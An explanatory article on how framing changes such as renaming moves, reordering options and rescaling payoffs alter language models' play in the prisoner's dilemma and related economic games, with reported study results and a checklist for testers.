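# Testing whether language models play the game or the wording: framing changes in economic games

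## When two descriptions pose the same game

An economic game is a small situation with exact rules, in which each player picks a move and every player's reward depends on all the moves. Economists and psychologists have had people play such games since the early 1950s, mostly to study cooperation and bargaining. Researchers now have large language models play them too, by writing the rules into a prompt, asking for a move and recording the answer. The answers often change with the wording. A model may cooperate when the prompt is about two friends and defect when it is about two firms, even though the rewards are identical.

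The payoff structure of a game is what each player receives for every combination of moves, together with the number of rounds and what each player knows. Everything else in the description is the frame, including the names of the moves, their order on the page, the story, the language and the role the player has to assume. Two descriptions with the same payoff structure, apart from a change of units, are payoff-equivalent versions of one game. A framing test compares play across such versions, and a single stray sentence can spoil the comparison if it changes the payoff structure.

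### The prisoner's dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma, the best known of these games, is named after a story in which a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a second story. Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would rather have two caps than one. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep the cap or give it away. The two stories have the same structure. Each person does better by confessing or keeping the cap, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both do this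 than if neither does.

Without the stories, the game has two moves, cooperate and defect. The payoffs below come from *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), which used them for games between language models.

| Your payoff | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

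If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A player's best response is the move that has the highest payoff given what the other player does. Here it is defection in both cases, which makes defection a dominant move. A player can see this without predicting the opponent's move or knowing the opponent's payoffs. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, whereas two cooperators would get 3 each. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

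Repeating the game matters because players can respond to each other's earlier moves. A player using tit-for-tat, the simplest rule for doing so, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The rule combines reciprocity (answering cooperation with cooperation) and retaliation (answering defection with defection). Against a tit-for-tat player, cooperating for ten rounds earns 30 points, while defecting for ten rounds earns 14 (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine).

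The best score against tit-for-tat over ten rounds, however, is 32, from cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate. If both players know that round ten is the last, both have this reason to defect in it. Round nine then has no future cooperation to protect, so defecting there also raises a player's score, and the same argument applies to each earlier round, back to round one. This reasoning needs a known final round, and there is none if each round is followed by another with some fixed probability. In that case, a single defection against tit-for-tat gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 points in the next round (0 instead of 3) if the player then goes back to cooperating. It does not raise the expected score if the chance of a next round is at least two thirds. Defecting for good does not raise it once that chance reaches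 one half. Cooperating is therefore a best response to tit-for-tat when the chance is two thirds or above. John Nash distinguished the two kinds of repetition when he commented on the first experiment with the game, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at the Rand Corporation in 1950. People still miss the distinction, but a prompt that announces ten rounds poses a different game from one that leaves the number open, even if the payoff tables are identical.

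### Other games

Game theorists write the four payoffs as letters: R, the reward for mutual cooperation; T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator; S, the "sucker" payoff of the lone cooperator; and P, the punishment for mutual defection. The prisoner's dilemma is any game with T > R > P > S. Other orders give other games, and Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, built four games by assigning the same numbers, 10, 5, 3 and 2, to these payoffs in different orders.

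| Game | Order of payoffs | R | S | T | P | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 | Defect, whatever the other does |
| Snowdrift (chicken) | T > R > S > P | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 | Do the opposite of the other |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Do the same as the other |
| Harmony game (prisoner's delight) | R > T > S > P | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 | Cooperate, whatever the other does |

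In the usual story for snowdrift, two drivers are stuck behind a bank of snow. Each would rather stay warm while the other shovels, but would shovel alone rather than spend the night there. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone, so hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter does the same. The harmony game is hardly a dilemma, since cooperation is best for both the individual and the pair. This makes it a useful check on whether a model follows payoffs.

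The prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift in this table differ only in that the 2 and the 3 are swapped. Someone who accidentally swaps them while editing a prompt turns the prisoner's dilemma into snowdrift, which has no dominant move.

In games without a dominant move, the best choice also depends on what the player expects the opponent to do. With these payoffs, cooperating is better in the stag hunt when the player puts the chance that the opponent will cooperate above one in six, and in snowdrift when the player puts it below one in six. Anything in the prompt that moves this estimate across one in six can change the best move, even if the payoffs stay the same. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the best move is the same whatever the player expects.

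Three further games have no two-by-two table. In a public goods game, each member of a group receives some points and decides how many to put into a common pool, which pays out to everybody. Bin Tareaf's version has four players with 20 points each per round, and every point in the pool returns 0.4 points to each of them. A contributor loses 0.6 points on every point contributed, while the group gains 0.6. If all four give everything, each ends the round with 32 points. If one player keeps everything while the other three give everything, that player ends with 44. Contributing nothing is the dominant move in a single round, but people typically start by contributing about half their points and give less in later rounds.

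In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, say 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about points would accept any offer above zero. According to averages that Bin Tareaf collected from meta-analyses, people offer 40% of the sum and reject 16% of offers. The dictator game removes the responder's veto, so the first player decides how much to hand over. Giving nothing earns that player the most points, but people give away 28% on average.

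### Changing the units

Multiplying every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by 10 and adding 2 changes the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 to 32, 2, 52 and 12. Defection still dominates, because it yields 52 rather than 32 against a cooperator and 12 rather than 2 against a defector. Mutual cooperation still beats mutual defection, by 32 to 12.

Any other positive multiplier and any other constant would have done as well. The constant stands on both sides of each comparison and cancels. The multiplier stretches all the gaps by the same factor and reverses none of them. Averages over uncertain outcomes stretch in the same way, so a player who is unsure of the opponent's move arrives at the same decision as before. So does a player in a repeated game: a single defection against tit-for-tat now gains 20 points and costs 30, and the chance of a next round at which it stops paying is again two thirds. (The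 added constant would matter if the players' moves could end the game early, because then it would reward staying in.)

Two descriptions can rank the payoffs in the same order and still pose different games. Squaring the prisoner's dilemma payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1 gives 9, 0, 25 and 1, which keeps their order and leaves defection dominant in a single round. But two players who take turns exploiting each other now average 12.5 points a round, more than the 9 they would get by always cooperating. Under the original payoffs, they would average 2.5 by taking turns and 3 by cooperating. Many definitions of the game therefore also require R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, to be at least the average of T and S, the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited. With the squared payoffs, cooperating every round is never a best response to tit-for-tat, however long the game is likely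 to last.

In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, Tewolde (2021) proved a general result about rules that convert each player's payoff in each outcome into a new number. A rule that leaves best responses unchanged in every possible game must multiply payoffs by a positive number and add a constant. The same is true of a rule that leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged in every possible game. Other rules can work in particular games, as squaring does in the single-round dilemma.

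The theorem permits slightly more changes to the payoffs than a tester should. It allows each player a separate multiplier, and the constant can depend on what the other player does. Suppose that in the original game both players receive 4 extra points whenever their opponent defects. The lone cooperator's payoff rises from 0 to 4, and the payoff for mutual defection rises from 1 to 5. Defection is still the best response to either move, as Tewolde proved, but mutual defection now pays 5 and mutual cooperation 3. The game is no longer a dilemma, and the move called "cooperation" now harms both players. For a study of cooperation, the safe rule is to apply the same multiplier and the same constant to every number in the table.

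The change of units must also apply to payoffs outside the main table. Some versions of the dilemma offer a third move, opting out, with a payoff between P and R. Suppose this payoff is 2 in the original game, where opting out is the best response to a defector. After the change of units, the payoff must be 22. If the writer leaves it at 2, opting out becomes a worse response to a defector than defecting, and the new prompt describes a different game.

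### What the prediction assumes

The arithmetic concerns utilities, numbers that measure how much a player wants each outcome, all things considered. A prompt instead gives payoffs in points, dollars or years in prison. Treating those payoffs as utilities is an assumption, one that economists have long debated for human players. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, called the rules that an experimenter hands out a "game protocol" and pointed out that they don't define a game until the players' preferences are specified. Weibull argued that when people depart from the predicted play, the experiment refutes a joint hypothesis about their preferences, rationality and knowledge. Someone who turns down 10 points out of 100 in the ultimatum game may be reasoning well but dislike being treated unfairly.

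The same gap can give a player a sensible reason to respond to a mere change of units. A player might dislike betraying a partner as much as losing 3 points. In the original dilemma, defecting against a cooperator is then worth 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 for cooperating, and defecting against a defector is worth 1 − 3 = −2, less than the 0 for cooperating. This player always cooperates. If the payoffs change to 32, 2, 52 and 12 while the dislike of betrayal stays at 3 points, defecting is worth 49 against a cooperator, compared with 32 for cooperating, and 9 against a defector, compared with 2. The same player now always defects.

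Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, attach this very condition to their prediction that multiplying the payoffs should have no effect. It holds for an agent whose whole utility is the stated penalties and whose choices do not depend on how the numbers look. Their prompts also contained a story about a criminal interrogation and a line about the player's character, and neither of these scales with the numbers. (All five models that they tested did change their play.)

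Both versions must also give the player the same goal. In Lorè and Heydari's prompt about a meeting of two chief executives, the goal is "the largest profit to your firm, measured in points". In their prompt about two friends, the goal is to pick what is best for the friendship and fits one's personal values, again "in points". The payoff sentences are identical, but a model that cooperates more with the friend may be following its instructions, so the comparison mixes a change of story with a change of objective.

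A goal can also contradict the numbers. Han and colleagues used a version of the dilemma in which the numbers are penalties, and the player's task is to keep the total low: 2 each if both cooperate, 6 each if both defect, and 0 for a lone defector against 10 for the lone cooperator. In the Arabic and Chinese templates, which the team reused unaltered from an earlier project, the table lists penalties but the goal sentence is about maximising a reward. A player who took that sentence literally and tried to collect high numbers would always cooperate, because cooperating yields 10 rather than 6 against a defector and 2 rather than 0 against a cooperator. The experimenter would then record a selfish choice as cooperation. Han and colleagues noticed the fault and therefore treat their five languages as five separate stimuli.

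Finally, both descriptions must have the same number of rounds and the same opponent, and give the player the same record of earlier moves and the same information about when the game ends. In self-play, where both players are copies of one model, both see the new wording, so each may be reacting to the other's changed moves as well as to the words. A fixed opponent, such as a program that plays tit-for-tat, avoids this problem.

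### Form changes and content changes

Some changes to the frame, here called form changes, present the same information differently. Others, here called content changes, add or remove meaning. Bin Tareaf built a test instrument around this division. Form changes include listing the two moves in the opposite order, retelling the history of play as prose instead of a table, setting out the player's character in bullet points, and adding a summary of statistics that the history already contains. Content changes include giving the player a selfish character and relabelling the moves as acting fairly and exploiting. Bin Tareaf's second category also includes the size of the group and the length of the player's memory, which are not content changes because they belong to the payoff structure. In a public goods game with a fixed return per player, for example, a larger group makes each contribution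 worth more to the others.

A change of form, such as reordering the options, is neutral because the player has the same facts before and after it, whatever the player wants and whatever it believes about its opponent. No preference about outcomes gives a reason to cooperate when cooperation is listed first and to defect when it is listed second. If play shifts anyway, the likely explanation is brittleness, meaning that behaviour depends on features of the prompt that should not matter to the task. This reasoning holds for the single-round prisoner's dilemma but has a small gap in the stag hunt. Two hunters who only need to settle on the same move might both choose whichever is listed first, and they would then have a good reason to respond to the order.

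Each time a tester treats a content change as neutral, they have to show, or openly assume, that the new words do not change the player's goal, stakes or beliefs about the opponent. The word "exploiting" suggests that somebody would disapprove, which matters to a player with scruples. A story about friends may raise the expected chance of cooperation, and in a stag hunt that alone can change the best response. People respond to such cues too. Lorè and Heydari cite an experiment in which players' choices depended on whether the game's title mentioned Wall Street or a community.

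Some changes are hard to classify as form or content. "C" and "D" are the textbook initials of cooperate and defect, so replacing them with "A" and "B" may remove a hint. Multiplying the payoffs is a change of form if only points count, but if the points are dollars, a reader may reasonably think more is at stake. In doubtful cases, it is safer to treat the change as one of content and supply the argument.

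### A checklist before the first run

1. Write out the payoff table of each version from the wording of the prompt alone, for both players. Turn penalties into negative payoffs.
2. Find the multiplier and the constant from two cells and test them on the rest. If 0 has become 2 and 5 has become 52, the multiplier is 10 and the constant 2, so 3 and 1 must have become 32 and 12.
3. Convert every other amount in the prompt to match. A complete payoff for a round, such as the one for opting out or one quoted in a worked example, takes both the multiplier and the constant. An amount that the rules add to a payoff or subtract from it, such as a starting sum or the cost of punishing, takes the multiplier only: a cost of 1 becomes 10, not 12. A running total takes the multiplier and one constant for each round played, so 9 points after three rounds become 96.
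4. Work out the best response to each move in both versions, and check which move benefits both players if both pick it. For a repeated game, also compare steady cooperation with taking turns.
5. Read the goal sentence against the table. It should name the same objective in both versions and point the right way, towards low penalties or high rewards.
6. Compare the number of rounds, whether the player knows it, how much history appears, whether the players move at the same time, and who the opponent is.
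7. Put the two prompts side by side and mark every remaining difference as form or content. Write down, for each content change, why it should leave the goal, the stakes and the expected behaviour of the opponent alone.
8. Feed the scoring program invented replies in both versions and confirm that it still counts the right move as cooperation after any relabelling. Look at what it does with a reply it cannot read; the program that Han and colleagues used asks again up to twice and then records a defection.
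9. Compare the finished text with the template character by character, above all in scripts that a wrong file encoding can corrupt.

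## Renaming and reordering the moves

When a prompt asks a language model to choose a move by answering with one word, such as "Cooperate" or "Defect", the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the text and then draws one. The payoffs in the prompt affect these probabilities, but so do the rest of the text and the word patterns the model learned in training. A model may therefore favour the letter A, the first option listed or a word with pleasant associations without comparing the payoffs.

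Two changes expose these leanings. Reordering puts the other move first but keeps each name with its own payoffs. Renaming gives the moves new names, or swaps their current ones, and leaves the payoffs where they were. The two tests catch different faults. For example, a model that always answers "A" will pass any reordering test, because reordering doesn't change which move is called A.

### Listing the other move first

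SILICA, the test instrument that Bin Tareaf built around the division between form and content changes, dates from August 2026. It puts twelve open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) through five settings:

- a prisoner's dilemma of ten rounds;
- a public goods game, with and without the option of paying to punish other players;
- a set of one-shot bargaining games;
- a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 points, receive what they request, and earn a bonus of 20 for requesting exactly one point less than the other;
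- a naming game, in which 24 players meet in random pairs and try to settle on a common name.

Each model plays every game against itself, and each test changes only one thing in a fixed baseline prompt, so a shift in play has only one possible cause. Because the models draw their answers at random, two runs of the same prompt can differ. Bin Tareaf therefore ran the baseline of each repeated game 30 times per model and each changed version 10 times, and compared the two sets of runs.

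One test reversed the order in which the prisoner's dilemma prompt listed the two actions, without changing any word or payoff. Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points, from 85% to about 27%, and every run with the new order had less cooperation than every baseline run. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell by 40 points from a baseline of 94%, with some overlap between the two sets of runs. Ten rounds of self-play probably enlarged these effects. If the new order makes one copy defect in the first round, the other may retaliate in the second, and a slight initial tendency to defect then grows into a long run of defection.

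Most form changes had much less effect. Across the three settings that allowed a statistical test, form changes shifted play significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons (11%), and content changes did so in 56 of 111 (50%). Some of the eight shifts were drastic. When Bin Tareaf presented the player's character in a table instead of a sentence, Phi-3 went from agreeing on a name in 90% of runs of the naming game to never agreeing.

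In the first fraction, Bin Tareaf left out comparisons in which every run had the same result, as happens when a model cooperates in every round under both versions. Play did not change in those cases, so the true share of form changes that moved play is below 8 in 71. But ten runs can miss a modest shift, so the remaining 63 comparisons do not prove that the models ignored the change. The second fraction covers more than changes of meaning. Besides group size and memory, it includes the randomness of the model's sampling and an instruction to reason step by step, which by itself lowered Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points.

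All twelve models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf makes no claim about frontier models. The results show that an order effect can be very large, which is reason enough to test for one in any new model.

### Letters and positions

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) measured models' preference for one move's letter over the other's. The models played two-by-two games with moves called A and B against an opponent who chose at random with fixed probabilities. The researchers drew each game's payoffs at random, so A was the better move about half the time. A player who follows the payoffs should then pick each letter about equally often, and picking A more often shows a bias toward that letter.

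Suppose a model picks A in 90% of the games where A is better and in 40% of the games where B is better. The model responds to the payoffs, since the two rates differ by 50 percentage points. But if each move is better in half the games, it picks A in 65% of games overall, which is 15 points too often. It makes the wrong choice in 40% of the games where B is better, compared with 10% of the games where A is better.

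Sobotka and colleagues found this kind of asymmetry in 1,000 games. They estimated the model's prediction of the opponent's move from its internal activity, then worked out the best response to that prediction. The model often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was A, but when it was B, the probability was much lower and varied widely from game to game. Because A was also listed first, this could have been a bias towards either the letter or the first option, so the researchers repeated the test with B first. A still received the extra probability, and they concluded that the bias was towards the letter.

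The direction of the bias differs between models. GPT-5.4 mini, answering without a reasoning step, leaned towards B. The bias mostly disappeared in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reason in writing before they answer. It also shrank in the open-weight test when the researchers included the estimate of the opponent's behaviour in the prompt, perhaps because the model then had less to work out in the single step that produces the letter.

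Letter and position can also act together, as Bin Tareaf found in the naming game. At first, all the players saw the same ten names in the same order. Six models reached agreement after 50 interactions, the earliest point the program could detect. In the five models with a full record, the players agreed from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf initially concluded, wrongly, that the models were recalling a convention and did not need to negotiate one. When each player was then given its own shuffled list, the same five models still converged, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions. A shared preference for the top of the list could not explain this agreement. The models also shared a preference among the names, and the common order had helped them act on it.

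The original program also wrongly recorded the first name in the list whenever it could not read a reply. In a two-move game, this rule would create a false order effect, because unreadable replies would count as whichever move was listed first, cooperation or defection.

### From "Cooperate" to "Circle"

A move named with an ordinary word has associations as well as letters and a position. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, removed the familiar wording of the prisoner's dilemma in stages. Two Llama-3 models and two Qwen2.5 models each played 50 rounds of self-play. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own total payoff and to answer with one word.

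1. The first prompt has the title "Prisoner's Dilemma" and the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. It mentions that mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium and that mutual cooperation is "Pareto optimal", meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without hurting the other.
2. The second prompt omits the hint about the equilibrium.
3. The third presents the same payoffs as a neutral task for two players, without the name of the game.
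4. The fourth doubles every payoff and adds 1, which gives 7, 1, 11 and 3. This is a pure change of units.
5. The fifth replaces "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square".

The table gives the cooperation rate of the first player in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs where it is not zero. (The authors give none for the first row.)

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
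|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hint removed | 3 ± 1 | 100 | 100 | 91 ± 13 |
| Neutral task | 51 ± 39 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rescaled payoffs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 ± 16 |
| "Circle" and "Square" | 72 ± 32 | 52 ± 13 | 36 ± 29 | 47 ± 21 |

The three larger models cooperated in at least 89% of rounds when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". Removing the hint and the title and changing the original numbers made little difference to them, but renaming the moves lowered their cooperation rates by 48, 64 and 42 percentage points. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the effect lexical because it depended on those particular words and persisted through every other change they made. They also report a matching pattern in the smallest model's internal activity, which appeared only with those words.

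Full cooperation could be a sound strategy, since the prompt announces no final round and reciprocity can make cooperation worthwhile. The evidence against the larger models is that they cooperated less when "Cooperate" was renamed "Circle", even though the case for reciprocity was unchanged.

Llama-3-8B, by contrast, almost always defected in the named game but cooperated about half the time once the name was removed, although the payoffs were the same. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos infer that it had recognised a famous game and given the famous answer. The direction of the change supports this, but each rate below the first row comes from only three to five sampled runs, and this model's runs varied greatly. Its drop from 100% to 72% at the last step is too noisy to add much evidence for a lexical effect.

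The ladder also doesn't test the order of the moves, since "Cooperate" came first in every version that used the word. Position alone cannot explain the high rates, because the cooperative move presumably kept its place when it was renamed "Circle". But the word's effect might depend on its position, so the larger models might have cooperated less if "Cooperate" had come second. SILICA found strong order effects in other Qwen and Llama models. In an additional run, Qwen2.5-72B always gave its most likely word, and it chose "Circle" in all 50 rounds. That could reflect cooperation, a bias toward the word "Circle" or a bias toward the first option.

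Lekeas and Stamatopoulos acknowledge this problem in another game, the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to go to the same event but one prefers the opera and the other football. In eleven of the twelve pairings of different models, both players mostly or always went to the opera, which was both the first player's favourite and the first option on the list.

To test whether the result held beyond one payoff table, the authors generated 48 games with random payoffs and randomly assigned the labels "Circle" and "Square" to the moves. Six of these games were social dilemmas, in which each player has a dominant move but both would do better if neither played it. The three larger models cooperated in these dilemmas between 0% and 39% of the time. Random assignment prevents one shape from standing for cooperation in every game, but each game had only one assignment, so a preference for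 a shape could still look like a response to the payoffs. Llama-3-8B cooperated 95% of the time in one dilemma and at most 2% in four others. The cooperative move in the 95% case was "Circle", and a second run with the shapes swapped would have shown whether that mattered.

The six dilemmas also complicate the account of Qwen2.5-72B. It cooperated at most 1% of the time in each, compared with 47% in the disguised prisoner's dilemma. Both prompts used shapes and the same neutral text, so the missing words can't explain the gap. The payoffs are the obvious candidate, but the order of the moves and the assignment of the shapes also differed.

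### Is a shape a change of form or of content?

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos treat the names of the moves as surface wording. This view is defensible for a single round, where defection is dominant and a player who cares only about points learns nothing useful from the word "Cooperate".

A move's name can carry useful information over 50 rounds, because each player has to guess what the other will do and both read the same prompt. Two players who see "Cooperate" may reasonably expect each other to start with it, and they can then keep cooperating by reciprocating. Renaming the move "Circle" removes that shared cue, which could explain part of the fall in cooperation. Renaming "Defect" to "Square" also removes the implied disapproval.

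Replacing a loaded word with a shape is therefore a change of content, because it removes an evaluation and a hint about the opponent. If play shifts afterwards, the model is responding to what the words mean. That may be unwelcome in a model that is supposed to maximise points, but it is a different fault from brittleness. Exchanging "Circle" and "Square" is a change of form, because neither shape suggests anything about the game. Reordering the loaded words or the shapes is also a change of form. A shift in play after any of these changes of form indicates brittleness, except in coordination games such as the stag hunt.

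The last step of the ladder also replaced both words at once, so it cannot separate an attraction to "Cooperate" from an aversion to "Defect". A tester could separate the two by replacing one word at a time, though the prompt would look odd.

### Four versions that separate name, position and payoff

A tester can separate the three influences with one pair of neutral names. The tester calls the cooperative move "Circle" in half the runs and "Square" in the other half, and lists it first in half the runs under each name. This makes four payoff-equivalent versions. The next table shows the cooperation rates, in per cent, that three extreme players would produce, followed by invented figures for a more realistic player.

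| Cooperative move | Always cooperates | Always answers "Circle" | Always takes the first move | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Circle", listed first | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| "Circle", listed second | 100 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| "Square", listed first | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| "Square", listed second | 100 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Average | 100 | 50 | 50 | 55 |

In the mixed case, the model cooperates 70% of the time on average when the cooperative move is called "Circle" and 40% when it is called "Square", so the name changes the rate by 30 percentage points. It cooperates 65% of the time when that move comes first and 45% when it comes second, so the position changes the rate by 20 points. Averaging all four versions balances out both biases and gives a cooperation rate of 55%.

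Testers should always report the four rates along with their average, because models that choose in different ways can have the same average. A model that always answers "Circle" averages 50%, as does one that always takes the first move or one that chooses at random. Shuffling the names and order for every run hides the same differences unless the tester records which version each run used.

If a tester exchanges the payoffs of "Circle" and "Square" but leaves the labels where they are on the page, the cooperative move gets both a new name and a new position. This is the change from the first row of the table to the last. In the mixed case, the rate drops by 50 points, and the tester cannot tell how much of the drop is due to the name and how much to the position.

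To measure the effect of the loaded words, researchers can add two versions that use "Cooperate" and "Defect", one in each order. If the cooperation rates in these versions are 95% and 85%, their average is 90%, which is 35 points above the neutral average. Both averages cover both orders, so the difference is due to the words' meaning rather than their position.

The template that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used names the moves in a list, in the rows and columns of the payoff table, and in the final question. The main test should change the order in all three together, and later tests can change them one at a time to show which one affects the model's choice. New names must also replace the old ones in the record of earlier rounds, or the player will read about moves that no longer exist. Another reason to prefer whole words as names is that a program searching a reply for the letter A may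 match the English article instead.

It also helps to report the first round separately, because the players have not yet reacted to each other. Researchers should then run the whole set again with a second pair of names, since a model may favour one name in any pair, even "Circle" and "Square", which look neutral to a person.

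## Changing the numbers

Unlike most framing changes, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number has a predicted result. Game theory predicts exactly zero change in the choices of a player who cares only about the stated payoffs, so a tester can measure any shift against that prediction. If a model instead cooperates less once "Cooperate" is renamed "Circle", it is hard to say how large a drop would have been reasonable, because the word "Cooperate" has a meaning of its own.

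### One dilemma at ten scales

Han and colleagues tested the prediction on their penalty version of the prisoner's dilemma, which has an interrogation story and ten announced rounds. The moves are called Option A (defection) and Option B (cooperation). They multiplied the penalties by each of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1000, and changed nothing else in the prompt. The table gives a player's own penalty for two of these factors.

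| Your penalty | Scale 0.1: other cooperates | Scale 0.1: other defects | Scale 10: other cooperates | Scale 10: other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 0.2 | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| You defect | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 60 |

Because lower numbers are better, defection is dominant at both scales, but both players still do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The penalty for a lone defector is zero at every scale, so only the other three numbers change.

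Five commercial models each played against a copy of themselves. Each player was given a one-line character, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", which made four possible pairings. At each scale, a model played ten games for every combination of pairing and prompt language. With five languages, that was 200 games per model at each scale, and 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions in total. The next table gives the cooperation rates in per cent, with the plain average of the five models in the last column.

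| Scale | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Nano | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3 235B | Grok 4.20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40.7 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 47.6 | 27.4 | 47.7 |
| 0.1 | 37.9 | 54.0 | 69.4 | 49.4 | 44.0 | 50.9 |
| 0.25 | 37.1 | 64.4 | 87.2 | 45.5 | 81.5 | 63.1 |
| 0.5 | 42.7 | 59.8 | 80.0 | 43.2 | 63.0 | 57.7 |
| 1 | 45.2 | 57.6 | 77.4 | 41.6 | 80.9 | 60.5 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 63.7 | 71.0 | 42.7 | 91.0 | 62.6 |
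| 5 | 42.4 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 41.9 | 85.5 | 61.5 |
| 10 | 43.5 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 42.2 | 87.7 | 62.4 |
| 100 | 40.7 | 66.3 | 73.4 | 39.9 | 65.4 | 57.1 |
| 1000 | 40.1 | 65.3 | 68.2 | 41.1 | 86.5 | 60.2 |

Claude Haiku 4.5's rates varied least, between 37.1% and 45.2%, followed by Qwen3's, between 39.9% and 49.4%. Rates ranged from 68.2% to 87.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from 43.8% to 68.0% for GPT-5.4 Nano, and from 27.4% to 91.0% for Grok 4.20.

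Ten averages always differ a little by chance, so even a player who ignores the scale will show a gap between the highest and the lowest. A permutation test rules out chance as the whole explanation for each of the five models, but Claude's 8-point gap is still much weaker evidence than Grok's 64-point gap. When Han and colleagues ran Gemini again at four of the scales, its rates differed from the first run by at most 3.8 points, much less than its 19-point gap.

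The scale affected cooperation from the first round, before the players could react to each other. Grok's first-round cooperation varied by 76 points across the scales, Gemini's by 37 and Claude's by 18. These ranges are based on far fewer decisions than the full-game ranges, so chance inflates them more. Self-play may have enlarged the differences in later rounds.

### An average that fits no model

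The average in the last column rises by about 12 points between the smallest scale and the largest, but none of the five models rose by a similar amount. Grok rose by 59 points and GPT by more than 21, while Gemini fell by 11, Qwen by more than 6 and Claude by less than 1. The models also differed at the scales in between. At scale 0.25, for example, Gemini had its highest rate and Claude its lowest.

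In six of the ten pairs of models, the two curves are negatively correlated, so one tends to be low where the other is high. Averaging cancels much of this variation, and the pooled rate has a range of only 15 points, while the models' own ranges average 25. More games would make the pooled rate more precise, but it still wouldn't describe any of the models.

The upward trend in the average also depends heavily on Grok. Han and colleagues used an analysis that separates a shared effect of scale from effects specific to each model. When they left Grok out, the shared effect was no longer significant, but each of the other four models still changed with the scale in its own way. A tester who pooled several models and found no overall trend could wrongly conclude that the units don't matter.

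### Possible explanations

The story, the character line and the goal sentence don't change with the penalties, so a change of scale may alter how much the numbers matter relative to the rest of the prompt. For instance, a player with a fixed dislike of betrayal would cooperate at small scales and defect at large ones. Qwen's slight decline in cooperation fits this pattern, but GPT and Grok cooperated more as the penalties grew. Explaining their results this way would require a fixed pull towards defection that the advantage of mutual cooperation outweighs only when the numbers are large enough. The character line may be involved, since at the two smallest scales all five models cooperated more as "selfish" players than as "cooperative" ones. Removing that line or the story while keeping the penalties would test this explanation.

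The numerals themselves may also matter. Models process text in tokens, which are chunks of one or more characters, and "0.02" breaks into different tokens from "20". Penalties and rewards below 1 are also probably rare in training text. But decimal points alone cannot explain the changes in cooperation, because Grok cooperated about as often at scale 0.25, where the penalties are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, as it did at scale 1, where they are whole numbers. It cooperated least at scales 0.01 and 0.1, where no penalty exceeds 1.

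Han and colleagues ran a small control for notation on Gemini. Printing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed its cooperation rate by about 1 point, whereas raising the scale from 0.1 to 1, with three decimal places throughout, changed it by 9.6 points. This is evidence against an explanation based on trailing zeros. It doesn't rule out notation in general, because "2.00" and "2.000" both contain a decimal point and the researchers didn't compare either with a plain "2".

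A third possibility is that the models treat larger numbers as higher stakes, as a person might. In the human experiments that Han and colleagues review, stakes usually have modest effects. Contributions in public goods games change little, people offer a slightly smaller share in the dictator and ultimatum games, and responders reject fewer offers when the sums are very large. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), a report on public goods experiments in 134 Honduran villages, cites evidence that higher stakes alone do not make people contribute more or punish low contributors more.

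In people, the effects appear when the stakes are large compared with income, and they tend to point the same way within a given game. The models' results look different. Grok's cooperation tripled between scales 0.01 and 0.25, as the largest penalty rose from 0.1 to 2.5, then fell by 22 points between scales 10 and 100 and recovered by scale 1000. A player who took high stakes more seriously would have no reason to change direction like this. The models may still have learned some distorted link between large numbers and importance, which is the possibility Han and colleagues end on.

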